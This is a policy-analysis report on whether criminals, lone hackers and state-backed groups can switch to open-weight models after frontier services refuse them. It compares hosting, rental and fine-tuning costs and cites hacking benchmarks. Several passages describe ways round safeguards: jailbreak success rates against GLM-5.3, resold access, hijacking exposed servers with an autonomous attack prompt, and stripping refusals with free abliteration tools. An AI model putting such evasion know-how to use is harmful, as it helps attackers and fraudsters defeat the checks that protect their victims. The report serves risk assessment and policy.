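# Which misuse actors can replace restricted frontier AI services with open models

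## What counts as replacing a frontier service, and who would do it?

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse the logs of a break-in, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own system and used it to help work out what had happened.

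The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Hugging Face's account on his weblog, along with its complaint that the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face was defending itself, but a fraudster or hacker blocked by the same filters can try the same route.

The companies that build the strongest AI models mostly keep them on their own servers and answer customers' requests over the internet. A frontier service is this kind of access to one of the strongest models, under the developer's rules. A restriction is anything that keeps a user from the service's full capability. The most familiar restriction is refusal, in which the model declines certain requests because the developer trained it to. Developers also use filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. They ban accounts, ask users to prove who they are,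 close their services to whole regions, and keep some capabilities for customers they have vetted. Governments can also impose restrictions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, withdrew its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026, shortly after launch, because the US government asked it to.

Fear of what unskilled people might do explains much of this. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

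An open-weight model (open model for short) is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and alter it without using the developer's service. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer this term to "open source" because developers often publish the weights but keep back the training data or the full code. Without these, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch, but the weights matter most for running or changing it. Licences forbid some uses, but with limited effect. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

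*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control developers lose when they publish a model's weights. Users can easily switch off filters that sit outside the model, and they can retrain the model itself. The developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or recall them. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, it went back to the earlier version. It has no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, one of its open models, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

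### After a refusal

Someone turned away by a frontier service can give up, get around the restriction, use an open model hosted by someone else, run one themselves, or modify one. They can also try several of these.

A user who gives up after a refusal may abandon the task or only stop using AI for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user asked it to edit suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help.

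People can get around a restriction by rewording the request, opening another account or buying access from a reseller. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that it traced to a Russian-language operator, apparently affiliated with criminal groups, who used several accounts to work on malware and had some requests refused. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are not officially available in mainland China, but *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes middlemen who sell access there, some using stolen credit cards. Claude reportedly sells there for as little as a tenth of the usual price, though some sellers misrepresent what they are selling.

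A hosted open model runs on the servers of its developer or another company. The user reaches it over the internet and needs no special hardware, but the host can see and block requests. Self-hosting means running the model on hardware the user owns or rents. The NTIA, the US government's adviser on telecommunications policy, counts this as a benefit for hospitals and banks, which can use a model without sharing data with its developer. It also notes that the same privacy limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

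Altering a model can mean safeguard removal, which stops it from refusing, or capability fine-tuning, which is further training that makes it better at a harmful task. Safeguard removal doesn't make a model more competent, so on its own it doesn't help an attacker whose model isn't good enough. Of the two, only safeguard removal has become easy. It used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that somebody has already fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, so many people don't need to do it themselves.

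### When an open model is a substitute

Substitution here means using an open model for a harmful task that the actor would otherwise have done with a frontier service. It requires three conditions.

1. The actor can get an open model and run it, or can find a host who will.
2. The model is good enough for that task in that actor's hands.
3. The result beats the actor's other options, which include getting round the restriction and doing the job without AI.

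Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 easily counts as replacing a frontier service. The company had staff who could run a large model, GLM-5.2 was capable of reading the logs, and the commercial models had blocked the work.

The influence operation is a harder case because outsiders cannot tell whether anything replaced ChatGPT after it refused to do the planning. OpenAI reports that the wider Chinese effort used AI models on local machines, especially Chinese models, but does not report that one of them took over the planning. The effort also had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so people could have written the plan. Most of what OpenAI knows about the effort comes from the user's own status reports, although its investigators did find online activity that fitted some of the tactics in them.

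Whether an open model is good enough depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open one matching it. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months for the best open models. A lag of that size may ruin one project and not affect another, depending on the actor's tolerance for weaker capability, meaning how far below the frontier a model can be and still serve that person for that task. Someone who writes phishing emails in a foreign language can probably use a model well below the frontier.

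Whether an open model can replace a frontier service also depends on what the user can already do. Uplift usually means how much better someone does a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only ordinary internet search. That trial compared frontier models with a search engine, but for a novice whom those models refuse, the relevant comparisons are between an open model and the search engine, and then between the open model and a resold frontier account.

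If a reseller offers Claude at a tenth of the price, many people won't bother with an open model, and a count of open-model misuse would miss them. They would fail the third test but could still do the harm, so a low rate of substitution is not in itself evidence that restrictions work.

### Who the actors are

Most developers now publish frontier safety policies, which specify the precautions that particular dangerous capabilities would trigger, so they have had to describe, at least in outline, who might misuse their models. Zhang reviewed the policies of all twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and collected every description of a person or group who might misuse a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

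The twelve developers' descriptions of misuse actors have little in common. For weapons, Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind describes people with low to medium resources. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind names "well-resourced state actors". OpenAI's policy mentions "professional hackers". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an actor in either field. Magic, a small developer, is the most exact. It describes a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Few people have that combination of skill and budget, but the description is specific enough to design a test around, while "well-resourced" could mean almost anything.

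Zhang also notes that major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions. Their models are among those a refused user would turn to.

Zhang proposes replacing the labels with ratings of each actor on six attributes. Technical sophistication is skill with AI models, and prior domain knowledge is what the actor already knows about a field such as virology or hacking. Organisational capacity ranges from a lone person to an institution of a hundred or more. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and access the actor already has, financial capacity is what they could buy, and time horizon is how long they will keep trying, from under a day to more than six months. Zhang's work, a master's capstone at Tsinghua University posted in August 2026, draws on published research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybercrime. Nobody has yet tested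 whether two analysts would rate the same actor alike.

The technical scale has five tiers. Basic actors type prompts into existing interfaces. Intermediate actors can self-host, meaning they run and control their own model. Advanced actors build larger systems around a model, connecting it to tools and letting it work through many steps. Experts change a model's weights directly, and Pioneers do things the field had not thought possible.

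The distinction between the Basic and Intermediate tiers matters most for substitution, but Zhang's own example applies it inconsistently. One of the two worked profiles is a radicalised microbiology graduate student working alone in a shared university laboratory. Zhang rates the student Intermediate but describes them as having minimal experience beyond "basic consumer interfaces", which is the Basic tier. If the student is Intermediate, they can run an open model privately, but if they are Basic, they need a hosting service or a friend's help.

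The top of the scale is also out of date. It puts safeguard removal in the Expert tier, above building complex systems, which made sense when removal took deep expertise. Now an Intermediate actor can download a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. The Expert tier is still useful for classifying capability fine-tuning.

Money also has five tiers: under $1,000, up to $50,000, up to $1 million, up to $10 million, and over $10 million. Zhang based the boundaries on what attackers have spent. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, the Conti gang's ransomware campaigns cost between $1 million and $10 million, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-agent programme cost roughly $69 million. There is less evidence for the higher tiers, and Zhang calls the highest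 one preliminary.

An older scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, summarizes most of this. RAND (2024) devised it to judge who could steal a model's weights from a company, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses it unchanged. Each of its five operational-capacity levels (OC1 to OC5) covers operations roughly comparable to the following, or weaker.

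| Level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist with their own tools | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals with major infrastructure | Several months | Up to $1 million |
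| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's budgets closely match Zhang's money tiers, since Zhang drew on RAND's work. The skill columns do not match, because RAND measures skill in breaking into computers, not in running a language model. Even RAND's lowest level assumes some professional expertise, which many people who misuse AI will not have.

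Four groups recur in arguments about misuse. A low-skill opportunist is an individual with little money and no relevant expertise who depends on ready-made tools. A skilled lone operator has technical ability but no organisation. An organised criminal group divides roles among several people, commits crime for profit, and can buy skills and services. A state-backed actor is a group that a government runs, funds or contracts. The table places these groups on Zhang's tiers and RAND's levels. The placements are this reference's own judgement, and the ranges are deliberately wide.

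| | Low-skill opportunist | Skilled lone operator | Organised criminal group | State-backed actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic | Intermediate to Expert | Intermediate to Expert, partly bought in | Advanced to Pioneer |
| Prior domain knowledge | None, or knows the concepts | Trained to skilled | Knows the concepts, to skilled | Skilled to authoritative |
| Organisation | Alone | Alone | About 5 to 100 people | Usually dozens to thousands |
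| Infrastructure | Publicly available | Public, plus own tools | Own or rented, built for the purpose | Large and lasting |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Under $50,000 | $1,000 to $10 million | $1 million upwards |
| Time | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months | Days to months | Months to years |
| Nearest RAND level | OC1 or below | OC2 | OC2 to OC3 | OC3 to OC5 |

The lone operator and the opportunist are both individuals with similar budgets, but they differ greatly in technical ability. The lone operator can self-host a model and perhaps retrain it, while the opportunist can do neither without help. However, a lone operator who publishes an altered model makes that help available to everyone.

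Contractors are hard to place between state-backed actors and criminal groups. A private hacking firm with twenty staff and a government client counts as state-backed, but its size and budget could resemble a criminal group's. The state may give it legal cover and a longer planning horizon, or only a fee. Criminal groups are also hard to classify, because they can buy the skills they lack. A gang with $200,000 and no technical staff can hire whatever expertise is for sale.

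Some people, like Zhang's microbiology student, are near-experts in the laboratory but beginners with AI. Calling them "skilled" or "low-skill" without naming the skill would be misleading, since they may have little need for a model's knowledge of biology but a lot of trouble running the model.

RAND's levels rate operations, not organisations. RAND classes a capable hacking group's attacks on untargeted or low-priority victims as OC2, but the same group may reach OC3 or above when it cares about the target. The group may likewise need a stronger model for some operations than for others.

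## What hardware, money and skill does each route to an open model take?

The cheapest way to use a large open model is to let a company run it. The user opens an account, sends requests over the internet and pays by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. One of the strongest open models of late 2026 is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in August as the successor to the model Hugging Face used on its break-in. Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026), one host's price page, lists it at $1.40 per million tokens it reads and $4.40 per million it writes. Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs $3 and $15, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*.

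At Featherless' price, writing a thousand 300-token emails costs about $1.32. Almost any low-skill opportunist can afford that, and Zhang's Basic tier of technical skill, typing prompts into an existing interface, is enough. They also need an account and a way to pay.

The host can read every request and see which account sent it, but may not check them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse harmful requests, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested these refusals in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, two simple techniques that don't change the model's weights got past the refusals 64% and 92% of the time. Neither worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

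Moonshot's models have had similar trouble. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security company Mindgard said it talked Kimi 2.6 out of its safeguards in a week-long exercise and obtained instructions for chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot and got no reply. A host can add its own filters and ban accounts, as Anthropic does, but it is unclear how many hosts of open models do so.

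### A small model on a personal computer

Someone who doesn't want a host to see their requests can run the model themselves, if they have enough memory. Every parameter takes up space, and how much depends on the number of bits the file uses to store it:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs about 15 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card with 24 GB. Developers usually publish parameters at 8 or 16 bits, and rounding them to 4 bits saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat. The card also needs memory for the text the model is processing, so the parameters can't fill it.

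An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 4 GB, which fits on a cheap laptop. Free programs download the model and set it up, so running it takes about as much skill as installing any other software.

Nobody else can see how a person uses a model that runs on their own laptop. The site that supplies the files may record the download, but the model then works without an internet connection. However, a model that fits on a laptop is much weaker than GLM-5.3, and how much that matters depends on the task.

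### A frontier-size model on rented processors

The same formula gives the hardware needed to run a large model privately. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, counts 753 billion parameters in GLM-5.3. Z.ai publishes the model at 8 bits per parameter, so the weights need about 753 GB of memory. The usual hardware for a model of this size is Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor with 141 GB of memory. Six would hold the weights, with little room for anything else. *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a free program for serving large models, lists one machine with eight H200s as sufficient.

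GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 39 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes it faster than its size suggests but doesn't reduce the processor memory needed, because different tokens use different parameters.

The memory a model needs depends heavily on its precision. At 16 bits, GLM-5.3 needs about 1,500 GB and sixteen H200s, the configuration in APXML's *GLM-5.3*. A one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 500 GB, or at least seven processors with 80 GB each. Local AI Master puts Kimi K2.6, a model of that size, at about 520 GB. Published files are often slightly larger than the formula gives, probably because developers keep some parameters at higher precision.

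The table shows the formula's results for four open models. The rent is based on $3.79 an hour for each H200, the price Tom's Hardware found at the rental company Runpod.

| Model | Parameters | Bits | Memory for weights | H200s | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 8 | 320 GB | 3 at the least | $11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 4 at the least | $15 |
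| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 8 | 753 GB | 8 | $30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 16 | 1,507 GB | 16 | $61 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 16 | $61 |

GLM-5.3-Flash is a smaller version of GLM-5.3, and the two are easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3's weights take 306 GB of memory. That is about right for Flash, which has 320 billion parameters according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, but it is less than half of what the full model needs.

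Kimi K3 is harder to run. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing power, says the published files total 1.56 TB and recommends about 2 TB of memory spread over several machines. Running a model across several machines takes more skill than running it on one. Thunder Compute, another seller, says H200s can load K3 but must convert its number format while running it, so the $61 in the table buys a slower service than newer processors would give.

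A machine with eight H200s rents for $30.32 an hour, which is about $730 a day or $22,000 a month. A five-hour rental costs about $150, and an opportunist's $1,000 pays for 33 hours. RAND's $10,000 budget for a professional opportunist (OC2) lasts about two weeks. Tom's Hardware estimates that buying the machine would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Renting GPUs still makes little financial sense for most users. Tom's Hardware calculates that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented H200s would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, assuming 100 tokens a second. Featherless, a hosting service, would charge $440 for the same number of tokens. Renting costs so much more because 100 tokens a second is roughly the speed of one conversation, while a host can use a machine like this to serve many customers at once.

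The break-even point is the hourly rent divided by the host's price per token. At $30.32 an hour and $4.40 per million written tokens, that is 6.9 million written tokens an hour, or about 1,900 a second. Nineteen of those conversations running without a pause would reach it. Automated agents read far more than they write, and hosts charge for reading too. Suppose an agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, and the host has eight of those ten stored from earlier requests, for which Featherless charges $0.26 per million. Each million written tokens then costs $9.28 including reading, and break-even falls to about 900 written tokens a second. With processors at $2 an hour each, roughly what Anthropic assumed for its own work, it falls to about 480.

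An operation that keeps dozens of agents busy day and night might reach these figures, but one person with one agent comes nowhere near them. Below that level, the reason to rent hardware is privacy or the freedom to alter the model, and the renter pays perhaps ten or twenty times what a host would charge.

Some users report cheaper ways to run these models. Since a mixture-of-experts model uses few of its parameters at a time, most of the weights can sit in a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper than GPU memory. *GLM-5.3-Flash FP8 running on 2×L40S* describes running Flash offline with two workstation processors and a server CPU. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes second-hand server parts for K3. Both are users' own accounts, and copying them takes patience and considerable technical confidence.

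Renting a machine takes what Zhang calls Intermediate skill. The user has to choose the machine, install serving software and load several hundred gigabytes of weights. Someone comfortable with a command line can do this with guides like vLLM's, and a frontier model will usually explain the steps, since the request looks like one any company might make. The rental company knows who pays and can tell that the machine is busy. Unlike a company that hosts the model, it doesn't normally receive the prompts, though it could probably inspect the machine if the police asked.

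### Other people's servers

Some people run a model on their own machine and leave it open to the internet without a password, so a stranger who finds it can use it for free. In January 2026 Newsmax carried a Reuters report on a study of such machines by the cybersecurity companies SentinelOne and Censys. Over 293 days, the companies examined thousands of publicly reachable models running on Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting. Many were versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Someone had explicitly removed the safeguards from hundreds of the models.

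The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that an owner gives a model, in about a quarter of cases, and they judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harm. That is roughly one in fifty of all the models observed, but the instructions for the other three-quarters are unknown. The figure describes what owners set their models up to do. The researchers also warned that outsiders could take over the machines for spam, phishing or disinformation, but a count of exposed machines doesn't show how many people misuse them this way.

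Later evidence does show people trying to hijack exposed models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most only probed for models or tried stolen account keys, but one group sent its whole working prompt. It instructed the model to look for victims, break in, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps with no human approval. The decoy carried out none of this, so Symantec couldn't tell whether a typical exposed model could have done it.

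The owner of a hijacked server pays for the computing, and the attacker stays anonymous with no account for a provider to ban. The attacker gets whatever model the owner installed, so quality varies.

The tool in Symantec's case also searched for company gateways that lead to paid commercial accounts, and its operators had prepared prompts to get a commercial model to comply. Hijacking, like buying resold access, is therefore a way around a frontier service's restrictions as well as a route to open models. Building such a tool takes real hacking skill, but using one unprotected server whose address is already known takes almost none.

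### Removing the safeguards

A model obtained by any of the routes described so far may still refuse requests, because most open models come with some safety training. The most popular way to remove it, now called "abliteration", builds on a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and his colleagues. They found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refuses a request, and that a model without that part complies much more often.

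Removing the safeguards from small and medium models now takes little money or skill. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it. Financial Times reporters used a free tool to strip the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet that summarised their investigation in May 2026. The tool's developer told the reporters that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded over 13 million times in total. He had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

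Large models cost more to alter. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic needed 2,200 processor-hours, about $4,400, to alter GLM-5.3-Flash. The altered model refused 14% of harmful requests, and an altered version of the full GLM-5.3 refused 6%. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the full model also kept most of its normal abilities. This matters to misusers because early "uncensored" models had a reputation for being less capable than the originals.

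Only one person has to pay the $4,400. If that person uploads the result and a thousand people download it, the cost averages $4.40 per download.

NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives more than 6,500 for July, and CBS News later found over 8,000 under the search term "abliterated". These counts use different labels and search terms, so the trend is more reliable than any single number. They also include repackaged copies of the same model and many models too small to be much use to a serious attacker. The presence of the best open models matters more than the total. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found altered copies of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Hugging Face, along with an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder,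 told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version".

One uploader claims that their altered version of GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, close to the 6% that Anthropic's researchers achieved. The two figures come from different tests, and nobody has checked the uploader's.

Hugging Face prohibits models whose purpose is to break into systems or produce malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same person still offered another altered GLM-5.3 to users who accepted conditions on a form. The company didn't explain why it removed one and left the others. It may have left them up partly on principle as well as through neglect, since security researchers use altered models to simulate attacks, and a model that never refuses wasn't necessarily built for crime.

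Developers can try to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can prevent removal, because enough further training on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model. They think the practical goal is to make removal laborious.

### Training a model to be better at harm

Capability fine-tuning takes far more. In the most thorough public attempt, in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous others could make gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with machine-learning expertise, a good training system, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget, such as a seven-figure sum in dollars. At $2 per processor-hour, $1 million would keep 57 processors running for a year. This adversary could not build a model like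 gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further. The team used OpenAI's internal training system, which no outsider has.

The researchers first removed the model's safeguards by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to near 0%, and the model scored as well as before on a test of general science. They then tried to improve its biology and hacking skills.

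For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, using public and private data. A novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of that data. The researchers compared the result with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

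The hacking results were weaker. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero without hints. Other training and sampling methods added four percentage points at most. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts offline, but probably not against a live system, where they might attract attention.

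According to Wallace and colleagues, the return was poor because the original gpt-oss never refused their hacking tasks, so removing its safeguards did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up on a promising approach too early, and training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their training data was small and their tools simple. They also didn't give rival open models the same treatment, so they underestimated how dangerous those could become. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer, since it used the study in deciding to publish the model, but few outsiders could have tried as hard to make the model dangerous.

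GLM-5.3 is a reason to treat the hacking result as specific to one 2025 model. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so any gains came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did.

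The practice sessions may not account for all of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Both vLLM and Featherless describe it as "emergent", which suggests that part of it came from general training in programming. That would fit the OpenAI team's diagnosis, since a model that is already good at long tasks has fewer general weaknesses to hold it back. Either way, a company with its own large model, training system and staff did the work. The evidence for training by outsiders is mostly advertising. Stokel-Walker found a version of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face whose makers describe it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claim to have tested it on ransomware, but these claims don't establish that it is better than the original at such tasks.

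Developers may be able to make capability fine-tuning harder in biology by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's exposure to some biology data by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its scores. Casper and colleagues compare this with other teams' work, in which filtering sharply reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and that removing a whole scientific domain works better than removing a narrow topic. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

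### Does size confine misuse to the well-resourced?

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) argues that the size of the largest open models offers some protection, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. It concludes that the risk of misuse for these models is "concentrated among well-resourced actors". Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3 and so has a stake in the conclusion. Tom's Hardware similarly suggests that the cost of altering and running GLM-5.3 may be the biggest hurdle for an attacker.

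Serving and fine-tuning are treated together in the argument, but their costs are very different. A host will serve GLM-5.3 for $4.40 per million tokens. A user who wants privacy can rent the hardware for $30 an hour. A skilled lone operator can afford that and set it up, and an opportunist can afford it for a day or so but must find someone to do the setup.

Removing safeguards is also a form of fine-tuning, or close to it, but only one person needs to do it. Tse and colleagues warn elsewhere in the framework that one modification can put a compromised model in the hands of many users. This undercuts the idea that only well-resourced actors can misuse a large model.

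A misuser also doesn't need the very largest model. SemiAnalysis cites an August 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, in which GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3 at little more than a quarter of its size. Hardware and skill are a stronger barrier to misusing K3 itself, because running an altered copy privately takes several linked machines and the skill to manage them, which rules out most individuals.

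Capability fine-tuning at the frontier is concentrated in the way Tse and colleagues describe. It takes specialist data, a training system and perhaps a million dollars, and among the actors compared here, only state-backed groups and the richest criminal ones have that much money. But Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in hacking before publishing the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the benefit of that training for free.

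## Which misuse tasks can be done with a weaker model?

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but it is still weaker than the best closed models. How much this limits a misuser depends on the task as well as the person. With the same money and skill, a fraud gang could write its emails just as well using a two-year-old open model, but even the newest open model might not get it into a well-defended bank's network.

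### Tasks with a fixed bar

Some tasks have a standard that barely changes, such as translating a letter so that it reads as if a native speaker wrote it, or writing a script that runs and sorts a list of email addresses. Once a model does these tasks reliably, a better one adds little.

Open models have probably met this standard for years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Closed models could write fluent, persuasive text and simple scripts in 2023, so an open model well behind today's best should be able to do the same. This inference is based on the timing of model progress, not on tests of open models at fraud.

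The closest direct measurement is for hacking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When both models in a pair solved a task on every attempt, they differed mainly in price. Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. For tasks like these, price gives a misuser a reason to choose the open model even if no frontier service would refuse the request.

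### Long chains of steps

Most of AISI's comparison concerned harder work. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from those suited to a technical person with little security experience to those requiring ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

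AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier in hacking.

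Based on the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $85 on either Opus model, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

Simple arithmetic suggests why a weaker model would fall further behind on a long task. Suppose a model gets past each step with the same probability, and one failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing 32 steps is that probability multiplied by itself 32 times:

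chance of finishing = (chance per step)³²

If a task has 32 independent steps and all of them must succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes the task 19% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time finishes it 72% of the time. It would take many trials of a single step to tell the two models apart.

Real models can notice a mistake and try something else, so the formula is only a rough guide. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

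### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together later in July and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

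On average, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the US models, but it finished far less often. How often a model finishes is the better measure for an attacker who needs the final step, such as reaching the company's most sensitive data. An attacker who can profit from a few compromised machines along the way may not need to finish.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. A model gets a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the victim's machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

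The institutes had switched off the US models' safety filters, so a member of the public would get less help from those models than the tests measured. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The gap in scores therefore overstates what someone loses by turning to Kimi K3 after a US model refuses to help.

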